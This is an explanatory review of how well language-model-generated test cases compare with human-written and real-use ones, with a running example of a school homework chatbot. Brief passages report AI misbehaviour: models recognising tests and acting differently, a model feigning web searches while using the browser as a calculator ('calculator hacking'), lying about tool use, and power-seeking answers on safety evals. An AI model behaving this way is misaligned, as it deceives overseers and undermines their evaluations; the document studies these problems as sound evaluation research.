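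A generated test can also depend on a guess. For example, a function in youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, converts subtitle times such as "7s" into seconds. The human-written test covered a few ordinary times, an empty string and "abc". Gemini wrote a test that requires ".5s" to return 0.5, on the grounds that people often write numbers this way. Vathana and colleagues describe such inputs as malformed, and if they are, the function may be correct to reject them. The input ".5s" is an edge case by our definition, and the test can't show a fault until someone decides whether that format is allowed.

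### Finding many faults or one particular fault

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had the same information. The study used 500 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and 200 wrong programs that contestants had submitted for each problem. Correct programs supplied the right outputs, so the test writers only had to think of inputs.

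In one task, the test writer read the problem and wrote *N* inputs without seeing any of the wrong programs. If *F*(*t*) is the set of wrong programs that input *t* exposes, the score is

Cov@*N* = |*F*(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*t*ₙ)| / |*F*_total|.

Suppose one input exposes 100 of the 200 wrong programs and a second exposes 120, including 90 of the same ones. Together they expose 130, so the score is 65%. An input adds to the score only if it exposes a wrong program that the others missed, which rewards variety. This *fault coverage* differs from line coverage because running a faulty line doesn't count unless the output is wrong.

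In the other task, the test writer saw one wrong program and had to write a single input that would expose it. The table shows the results for two of the 19 models.

| Test writer | Fault coverage, 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | Exposed a given program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

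With 20 inputs, the best model nearly matched the experts. A writer can do well on this task by trying many kinds of input, such as very large numbers or empty lists, without knowing what mistakes people have made. The experts succeeded more than twice as often as any model when the task was to expose the fault in a given program, which requires working out what is wrong with it. Their lead was largest on programs with subtler faults, where they succeeded 91.8% of the time and Qwen3-32B 33.2%.

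The human figures come from two strong contestants who worked on 20 of the problems, so the small gap in fault coverage means little. The gap on individual programs is much too large to be explained by such a small sample. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have quickly become better at finding mistakes in programs, so current ones would probably do much better.

### Right answers and variety

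Models had more trouble with the expected answers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, studied 200 contest problems from another site, AtCoder. (This is a third Zhang group, separate from those that studied research ideas and model specs.) They note that when models write both an input and its expected answer, most of the pairs are incorrect. They therefore had models write only the inputs and ran the official solution to get the answers.

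Variety was measured by recording which wrong human submissions each test case caught. Two cases that catch the same submissions are redundant, however different they look. On easy problems, the generated cases were more varied than the official ones, which tended to be short and simple. On hard problems, the generated cases were less varied and did not distinguish between different mistakes. Combining cases from several models increased the variety. Showing a model a correct solution also improved its cases, particularly on hard problems, but a written explanation of how to solve the problem made little difference.

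Zhang and colleagues also compared the mistakes in wrong programs written by models and by people. They recorded each program's results as a list, with 1 for each test it passed and −1 for each it failed, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of lists. This similarity is the share of tests on which two programs have the same result minus the share on which they differ. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, so they had the same result on more than 90% of the tests. Human-written programs were much less alike.

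Tools like PICK can easily miss a mistake that all of a model's candidate rules share. People asked to write the same rule would probably make a wider range of mistakes, so their versions could reveal edge cases that the model's candidates would not.

### Ratings by software testers

Counting faults requires a program to test. Earlier in a project, testers often write *high-level test cases*, which describe in words what to try and what should happen. *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (Hasan, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 25 of 26 software practitioners said that deciding what to test was harder than writing the test code.

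Hasan and colleagues then had 26 people, mostly developers and testers, rate test cases for 52 software features from 1 to 5. The raters didn't know who or what had written each set. Students had written the human cases under supervision, and the LLaMA model had extra training on examples of the task.

| Quality | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.61 | 4.04 |
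| Relevance | 3.98 | 4.02 | 4.30 |
| Correctness | 4.23 | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| Ease of turning into test code | 4.33 | 4.30 | 4.43 |
| Readability | 4.51 | 4.54 | 4.46 |

The human-written cases scored highest on everything except readability, but most of the differences were small. Two people rated each set and agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.42), so a gap of 0.08 in correctness is very weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-4o fell furthest behind on relevance. For example, for a note-taking app that lets users arrange text in columns, it wrote a test for an invalid number of columns, which made no sense in that app.

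Both models also missed some edge cases that people had included. For a feature that let users add cover art to a media collection, the students tested what happens if someone uploads a PDF instead of an image, but neither model did. LLaMA sometimes wrote the same test twice in different words, such as "switch to delivery" and "switch to delivery from pickup" for a food-ordering app whose only options were delivery and pickup.

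These ratings are opinions, and nobody ran the cases to see what bugs they would find. The raters could have given high marks to a clear, sensible suite that, like suite A, would find no bugs. But they could judge whether the cases were relevant, which fault counts don't measure.

### Questions about a model's behaviour

The best-known comparison for tests of language models uses model-generated questions from Perez and colleagues (2022). Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* reports that crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels marking which answer showed the tested behaviour, sometimes a higher rate than for human-written sets.

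*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) examines about 24,500 of the multiple-choice questions, which cover 16 categories such as a desire for power. People wrote about a third of the questions, and models wrote the rest. If both sets measured the same tendencies, a model should respond similarly to both. But the results differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

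That doesn't necessarily mean the generated questions were better at exposing a desire for power. Some had faults that could have affected the answers, including labels such as "DON'T PICK THIS" beside an option. Others contained no question, or appeared more than ten times. The researchers also found that the entire answer key was reversed for some categories, including power seeking. If the 88% came from a reversed key, the real figure would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

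The researchers generated new questions with newer models and reduced the average gaps to 2–3 points, but only after telling the models which topics the human-written questions covered. The original gaps may therefore have come partly from differences in subject matter. To test for power seeking, a person might write questions about becoming president, while a model might write questions about controlling computer systems. The model being tested could reasonably answer the two sets differently.

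The human-written questions were also an imperfect standard. GPT-4o mini rated their quality 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the original model-written questions and 7.5 for examples written by Anthropic's researchers. Part of this difference may come from the scoring guide, which reserved scores of 8 and above for questions that put the model in a realistic situation. A direct question such as "Do you want more power?" could score at most 7, even if it was clear and had the right answer key.

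*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* also compares the questions without treating either set as correct. The researchers told a model to answer as a power-seeking system would, then as the opposite kind of system would. A question that gets the same answer both times probably can't detect the tendency. On this test, the new questions did better than both original sets in most categories but worse in some. For instance, many questions about self-awareness offered answers such as loving spicy food, which models wouldn't choose even when told to.

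### AdaTest: the model proposes and the person selects

People can recognise a bad test quickly but write new ones slowly, while a model can write hundreds but often gets the expected answer wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divided the work accordingly. Their tool, AdaTest, works as follows for a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral:

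1. A person supplies a few sentences on a topic and says how the program should label them.
2. GPT-3 reads several of these tests and writes many more like them.
3. AdaTest runs the new sentences through the program and puts the likely failures at the top.
4. The person looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them by subject.
5. GPT-3 uses the tests that the person kept to write the next batch.

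Repeating these steps moves the search towards sentences on which the program fails. One user began with "This is not good", which the program did not rate as at all positive. Three suggestions later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program labelled positive with 94% confidence.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool that helps people write tests from templates. In a separate comparison, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political comments that a content filter would label as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every comment themselves. They always worked unaided first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could account for at most a 2.5-fold improvement.

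These figures compare people with a generator to people without one, so they don't show that GPT-3 wrote better tests than people. GPT-3 could produce poor suggestions without much harm because AdaTest ranked them and a person discarded the invalid ones. The figures are from 2022, and a current model could probably write valid tests more often.

A smaller result bears more directly on preferences. Each participant wrote comments from their own political perspective and from that of someone on the other side. Six other people then judged whether they could imagine appropriately posting the comments written to represent their own side. They approved comments by people who shared their politics about twice as often as comments by people imagining an opponent's view. Even people had difficulty knowing what someone else would consider reasonable, and a model writing cases for a teacher it has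 never interacted with may have the same difficulty.

### AdaTest++ and CoDev

AdaTest gave its users little control over what GPT-3 suggested. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) modified it to create AdaTest++, which lets users request particular tests in ordinary language, such as sentences about immigration. AdaTest++ also offers prompts based on how six experts on algorithmic harm searched for failures. One prompt lets a user test a hunch by specifying part of a sentence and having the model fill in the rest.

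Six people from a technology company each used AdaTest++ for half an hour. They found an average of 0.83 failures per minute, compared with 0.6–2 in earlier studies of AdaTest. The earlier users had started with a specific topic, so the tasks weren't equally difficult, and the comparison doesn't show whether the changes in AdaTest++ made people faster or slower.

The users could also mark a result "Not sure", as in PICK. Those looking for faults in a sentiment program did this when it labelled "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" as positive. Nobody had specified whether the label should reflect the facts of her situation or the writer's attitude towards her.

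*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) presents CoDev, a later tool that reportedly found more bugs than AdaTest. CoDev also aims to reduce interference, where teaching a model to handle one subject makes it worse at another. The researchers trained one model on cases about a single subject and a second model on those cases plus cases about another subject. They then labelled 50 sentences about the first subject on which the two models disagreed. The added cases caused more new errors with AdaTest's data than with CoDev's. Both tools combine people and models, so we can't infer from this comparison how either would do against people working alone.

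### How far the software results apply to preferences

For the homework chatbot, the teacher's verdicts have to take the place of a contest problem's official solution. The models' poor record on expected answers therefore matters less if the teacher gives every verdict than if a model fills in some that the teacher never sees.

The evidence that models can produce many useful inputs probably carries over better. The wrong programs in the study by Yang and colleagues are similar to candidate rules, and a good input separates some of them from the correct program. Those programs came from thousands of real attempts, but nobody has a collection of 200 ways that people have misunderstood "help with homework". Without such a collection, we can't calculate what share of the misunderstandings a set of requests would expose.

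A fault count also gives every fault the same weight. Ten requests in which the chatbot wrongly corrects a comma would count for more than one in which it writes a pupil's essay, though the teacher would presumably care much more about the essay. People may be better at writing tests that find important faults because they know which situations matter to them. The lower relevance ratings for generated software tests are consistent with this, but those tests came from two models that are now old, and the raters weren't the intended users of the software.

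### Cases written by and for the same person

Neither GATE nor any of these studies compared people's own edge cases with generated ones to see which revealed more about what those people wanted. The closest evidence comes from AdaTest++, because Rastogi and colleagues recorded how users found each failure.

| Average failures per user | Written by the user | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
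| Sentiment program | 5.6 | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Question-answering chatbot | 7.3 | 12.3 | 19.6 |

The model wrote most of the failing tests in both tasks, but the table's counts for generated and user-written tests aren't independent. Users tended to begin with their own ideas and turn to suggestions later. They also steered the generator, so its tests could come from their ideas, and its earlier suggestions could prompt tests they wrote themselves. Each task had only three users, and the table doesn't show how long they spent on each method. It counts only failures, and whether a case fails may have little to do with how much it reveals about a person's preferences.

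To compare the two sources directly, researchers could ask each teacher to write ten awkward requests for the homework chatbot. A model would then write ten more without seeing the teacher's, and the teacher would give a verdict on all twenty. The teacher would have to write first, because reading the model's requests might suggest new ideas. Researchers could then use each set of ten to predict the teacher's verdicts on a separate set of real requests, and weigh the accuracy of the predictions against the time each set took. Repeating this with five cases from each set would show whether a mixture works better than ten from either source alone.

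## When generated cases misrepresent real use

A generated request can be useful even if no pupil will ever send it. If the homework chatbot writes a whole essay for an imaginary pupil, that one reply proves that this can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often the chatbot will write essays for real pupils. For that, we need cases weighted by how often they occur in real use, or a way to correct for the difference.

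Whether a set of cases is representative depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The same set might rank two chatbots correctly but give a very inaccurate failure rate for each.

### From a test score to a failure rate

Suppose pupils send the chatbot three kinds of request. Routine requests are clear under its instructions, ambiguous ones have two plausible readings, and conflicting ones set two of its rules against each other. A language model writes a test set that consists mostly of conflicting requests.

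| Kind of request | Share of use | Share of generated set | Chatbot's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Ambiguous | 4.5% | 30% | 4% |
| Conflicting | 0.5% | 60% | 30% |

The failure rate in use is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.045 × 4% + 0.005 × 30% = 0.52%.

On the generated set it is

0.10 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.60 × 30% = 19.2%.

That is 37 times the true rate, although the chatbot handles each kind of request equally well in both settings.

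Skew can also make the worse of two chatbots look better. Suppose a new version fails on only 15% of conflicting requests but on 0.4% of routine ones. Its failure rate on the generated set falls to 10.2%, while its failure rate in use rises to 0.64%. (A school might still prefer the new version if failures on conflicting requests do more harm.)

We can correct for skew by *reweighting*, which means multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of use and adding up the results. Here this gives 0.52% again, if we know the shares and the generated cases of each kind are typical of real ones. We also need enough cases of each kind. A generated set of 1,000 would include only 100 routine requests, and the chatbot would have an 82% chance of passing them all. The reweighted estimate would be about 0.33% if it did, and about 1.3% if it failed just one.

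Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request that the generator never writes. Suppose 2% of real requests include a photograph of a worksheet, and the chatbot fails on a fifth of those. If it fails on 0.52% of all other requests, its true failure rate is 0.91%. A test set without photographs would still give 0.52%, however we weighted it.

Testers often skew their cases on purpose. OpenAI's older tests had become too easy, so for GPT-5.4 it reported results on prompts that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". The stress test of model specs used only requests that force a trade-off, so its failure rates don't apply to ordinary use either.

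### Requests that the generator never writes

Other gaps are accidental. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered. The table shows some of the differences between the two sets.

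| Subject | Students' questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

Kucia and Gawlik could see that the calendar was missing because they took their list of subjects from the students' questions. Generating more questions would probably not have filled the gap. A random 165 of the generated questions covered 93% of the subjects in the full set, and the rest were mostly about other pages on the same subjects. Dong and colleagues' caveat about DELTA applies here too, since a result can be stable within a pool of cases that lacks something important.

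The generated questions were also longer, averaging 15.7 words to the students' 6.8. Some students just wrote "Timetable?". The chatbot searches for the right page before it answers. The search method that did best on the generated questions put the right page in its top five results for 89.6% of those questions, but for only 52.7% of the students' questions. The drop appeared in six of the seven largest subjects that both sets covered, so reweighting by subject would not have removed it. A simpler method did about as well on the students' questions (54.5%) and took 1.6 seconds per question instead of 2.7. Anyone who relied on the generated questions would have chosen the slower method with no gain in accuracy.

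The students' questions are an imperfect standard too. People may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, which would exaggerate the difference in length. The search scores also cover only the 165 student questions that a single page could answer. The answers to these were concentrated on so few pages that a program that always returned the same five popular pages would also have scored 54.5%.

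Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, report a similar gap for the Danish national encyclopedia, where a language model can rewrite a query before the search. Rewriting finds more articles but takes longer. Based on generated queries, over 90% of queries seemed to need rewriting, but only 27.8% of real queries did.

The gap may be smaller if real and generated queries are measured the same way. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which an ordinary search found nothing. With the extra step, searches found something for 93–95% of generated queries. On short keyword phrases, the generated queries that most resembled real ones, the ordinary search did 32.9 percentage points worse than the best method with the extra step. It must therefore have found something for about 60% of these phrases and nothing for roughly 40%, which would have needed the extra step by the standard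 used for real queries.

Generated cases can also contain cultural assumptions about users. When asked for homework requests, a model might write about pupils who each have a laptop and speak one language, and never about a pupil who shares a parent's phone and switches between Polish and Ukrainian. Neither study looked for such assumptions, and a teacher who shares them wouldn't notice them.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50–100 real questions from the people who will use a system. That is enough to catch common omissions. If a kind of request makes up 7.5% of use, as the academic calendar did, a random sample of 50 requests has a 98% chance of including it. But for a kind that makes up 0.5%, like our conflicting requests, even a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance.

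### The same few cases

A generator may also repeat itself within the kinds of case it covers. In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), Luan, Wei and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write 1,000 email addresses while software kept it to a valid format. They represented the format as a machine with 43 states, each roughly a position in an address, such as inside a quoted name. The addresses reached only 8 of these states, and none had a quoted name like "ann lee"@example.org. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the number of states reached to 10.

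Luan and colleagues then recorded which moves between states the model had already made and raised the probability of characters that led to rarer moves. The next 1,000 addresses reached 41 states. When they tested a real email-checking library with the addresses, the share of the code's branches that ran rose from 46% to 59%.

The model's only prompt was "Give me an email address", so it's not surprising that it wrote ordinary ones. A larger model asked for edge cases would probably have done better. The steered addresses were presumably less like the ones people type into forms. Greater variety helps a tester find faults, but it can make a set of test cases less representative of real use.

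Researchers disagree about how repetitive models are when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that a single model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the earlier paper's best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. They don't deny that this is repetitive, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

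Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to how the original study measured similarity. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. They found that two answers to the same prompt passed the study's similarity threshold 20–32% of the time even when they expressed different ideas. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) included them and found that answers from 23 models were more alike than people's answers in all 13 languages tested. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Using several generators should therefore produce more varied cases than asking one repeatedly.

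Better prompts also help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they reliably increased variety, but the gain may be superficial. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had a model write mathematics questions, first from a plain prompt and then with randomly assigned attributes and a filter against repeated wording. Variety in vocabulary rose from 7.1 to 8.7, above the 8.1 of a human-written set. Variety in the skills tested, estimated from how differently models performed from one question to the next, stayed at 0.37. Similarly, a batch of homework requests could mention volcanoes, football and Macbeth even though every pupil in it is asking for a finished essay.

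*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which generated search queries had more varied sentence structure than human ones but led to different evaluation results. Differences between generated and human sets can have little effect on some conclusions, though. Yuan and colleagues generated questions with added steps to correct errors and raise the difficulty. Twelve models' scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used human-made test.

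### Why invented cases can't replace random ones

Invented cases also have a theoretical limit. Freund and colleagues credit Eisenberg and Rivest (1990) with showing that, in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a program can't reduce the number of examples it needs by inventing questions of its own. In this standard model, a program must, with high probability, find a rule that makes few mistakes on future inputs. Those inputs come from the same source as the program's random examples, and the method has to work whatever the source is.

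An invented example shows the right answer but, unlike a random example, doesn't show what sort of input the model receives in real use.

Suppose a program has to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1. It can narrow the range to about a millionth with 20 queries by always testing the midpoint of what remains. If future inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it will then almost never make a mistake, whereas with 20 random examples its error rate would still be about 1 in 20. But if nearly all future inputs fall inside that last millionth, the program still can't reliably classify most of them. Its queries couldn't have revealed that the inputs cluster there, but a few random examples of those inputs would have made it obvious.

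The result limits how far invented questions can reduce the number of examples needed, but they can still reduce computing time. Freund and colleagues mention families of rules that programs can learn efficiently with such questions but not from random examples alone. Query by committee, the method they analysed, avoids the problem because it takes its questions from real inputs.

### Tests that look like tests

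A model that recognises a request as artificial may behave differently than it would in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of test, and wrongly classed 5.38% of the real ones as tests. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

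These figures don't isolate the effect of generated wording, because the tests included a mathematics competition and programming tasks based on real software. A model might also recognise a test when asked, but never think about it otherwise. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its reasoning for 1.2% of samples in one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI says such awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

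The homework chatbot may be an unusual case, because many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests involved requests for help with school assignments.

One remedy is to filter out unrealistic cases, as ConflictScope does with situations that users are unlikely to bring to a chatbot. But such a filter depends on a model's estimate of what real requests look like. It might well discard "Timetable?" as a badly written question, and it can't add cases the generator left out.

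Comparing generated material with real examples is a stricter check. To test coding agents without giving them access to live systems, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the responses of the agents' software tools. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Since the same model wrote and judged the responses, it could have missed flaws that another model would notice.

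### Tests built from real conversations

A tester can avoid many of these problems by starting from real conversations. OpenAI described an early version of this approach in 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed it as follows:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with a model already in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
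3. Have a judge model count how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour.
4. After release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model, and compare.

They tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four models in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts test only for disallowed content, such as sexual material. For such content, the method's predictions were right 92% of the time, while those based on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The difficult prompts also came from real users, so artificial wording can't explain their poor results. Selecting prompts because earlier models had failed on them seems to have been enough to make them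 poor predictors.

The method was worse at predicting the size of the rates. Williams and colleagues compared it with the assumption that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the method came closer on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall, though the assumption is hard to beat when most rates barely change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They think this happened mainly because their test set-up differed from the real product.

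Random samples also miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. And past conversations can't include what people will try once a model can do something new.

Few people outside the large developers have millions of conversations to sample. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore tried the same method with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the estimates were within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for six kinds of agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which those failures could occur.

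A school could use WildChat to look for general faults in its chatbot, but it would need its own pupils' requests to learn much about homework. It could also give those requests to a language model and ask for variations. The variations would stay close to real cases but share any gaps in the collected requests. For example, pupils who gave up on the chatbot after one bad answer would contribute very few requests.

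Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with scenarios written by a language model. Petri is designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception. Both methods had covered 11 models, and they agreed on which model was better aligned in 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll couldn't tell which of two explanations was right. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well under pressure, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about deception.

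### Whether value rankings predict behaviour

A harder test is whether generated cases can predict how a model will weigh particular values in other situations. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, tried this with 43,960 requests from the stress test of model specs. He used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of many contests into a ranking. It gives every value a strength θ for each language model, and the probability that the language model favours value *a* over value *b* is

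1 / (1 + e^−(θₐ − θ_b)),

with an adjustment for requests that lean towards one value. For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, so the formula predicts that it will favour drama 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini the strengths were 1.71 and −0.02, which gives 85%.

Tim calculated the strengths from a random 90% of the requests and used them to predict the outcomes of the other 10%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. Some models therefore seem to have fairly stable priorities, at least across these requests. The same generators wrote both sets of requests, so this test couldn't show whether the rankings apply to requests from other sources.

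He then used Petri to hold longer conversations with four of the models, using 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted better than chance which value a model would favour, though less well for GPT-4.1 mini, where the predicted differences were smaller. Since he had picked pairs with large predicted differences, these pairs were easier to predict than average. A language model also wrote Petri's side of the conversations.

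The rankings were little help in predicting refusals. Tim wrote ten requests that models might or might not refuse, then added details that appealed to values each model ranked highly. For Grok 4, which ranked "academic excellence" highly, he had the user mention doing well in exams. These details generally made no difference to whether the models complied. The one exception was Grok 4, which complied more often with some further requests that Claude wrote, though Tim accepts that this could be chance. He suggests that training gives models something like hard rules about refusing, which override their other priorities. If so, a school couldn't use such a ranking to predict whether its chatbot would refuse to write an essay.

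### Hard cases and bad rules

Edge cases are meant to be unusual, but a rule written to fit them may work badly on ordinary requests. Suppose a teacher is judging generated cases to specify how a chatbot should behave, and in most of them a pupil disguises an essay question as something else. The teacher might forbid the chatbot to comment on any passage of more than 50 words. This would defeat many of the tricks, but it would also stop the chatbot from helping the much larger number of pupils who want to know whether their own paragraph makes sense.

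Lawyers have a saying for this, "hard cases make bad law." In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), an English court refused to compensate a coachman injured when a defective mail coach broke down, because he had no contract with the man responsible for maintaining it. The court feared that ruling in his favour would open the way to endless claims. One judge accepted that this was hard on the coachman, but warned that such cases tend to produce bad law.

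Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), extended the worry to cases that aren't especially hard. A judge who makes a rule while looking at one dispute may assume the dispute is typical of everything the rule will cover. A teacher who has just read twenty requests from cheats could easily make the same mistake.

But the coachman's hardship may have been a sign that the existing rule was wrong. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled in *Donoghue v Stevenson* that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a consumer with whom it had no contract, and most people now think this was an improvement.

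Philosophers have had a similar argument about self-driving cars. A trolley problem might ask whether a car should carry on and kill five people or swerve and kill one. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argued that such cases receive too much attention. They assume that the car can't avoid a collision but still has enough control to choose whom it hits, and these assumptions are hard to reconcile. The cases also distract from mundane decisions, such as how much to slow down at a crossing with a poor view. That decision trades safety against journey time, and its effects add up because every car with the same software makes it many times a day.

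Geoff Keeling replied in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that it doesn't matter if trolley cases hardly ever happen, because their purpose is to help us work out which moral considerations count. Those considerations also bear on how a car should distribute risk in ordinary traffic.

Both points seem right to us, and they suggest using strange and ordinary cases for different jobs. A trolley problem can show that someone thinks the number of people at risk matters, but an engineer can't use it to choose a speed at a crossing. Similarly, a disguised essay question can show the teacher that it matters who does the thinking, but the teacher should try any new rule on a batch of ordinary requests before adopting it. The 50-word limit would fail this check almost immediately. A rule that harms only a few pupils might pass, because a small batch may not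 include any of their requests.

### Mixing generated and real cases

Generated and real cases have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for its customer service agents. Nubank first screens the agents with simulated conversations, which it can run in batches of 100 in under ten minutes. These have caught failures in the agents' use of tools. Release decisions still depend on results with real customers. The simulations use fake versions of any tool that would change a customer's account, so they can't reveal faults in the real tools.

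How to divide the effort depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a school can grade 1,000 of the homework chatbot's replies. The table compares three ways to choose the requests, using the shares and failure rates from the start of this section. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to random sampling. The last two rows use reweighting.

| How the school chooses requests | Routine, ambiguous, conflicting | Standard error, overall failure rate | Standard error, conflicting requests |
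|---|---|---|---|
| At random from real use | about 950, 45, 5 | 0.23 points | 20 points |
| The generated set | 100, 300, 600 | 0.43 points | 1.9 points |
| A mixture | 400, 300, 300 | 0.22 points | 2.6 points |

The school would learn almost nothing about conflicts from random requests alone, and if it used only the generated set, the error in the overall rate would be nearly as large as the rate itself. The mixture estimates the overall rate as well as random sampling does and also gives a good estimate for conflicts. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling.

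These figures assume that the school knows the share of each kind of request, and that the generated conflicts are as difficult as real ones. The school can estimate the shares by sorting a few thousand real requests, which takes much less work than grading the replies. To check the difficulty, it could collect the few real conflicts it finds and see whether the chatbot fails on them about as often as on the generated ones. It would need to repeat both checks after release, because pupils will change what they ask for once they learn what the chatbot can do.
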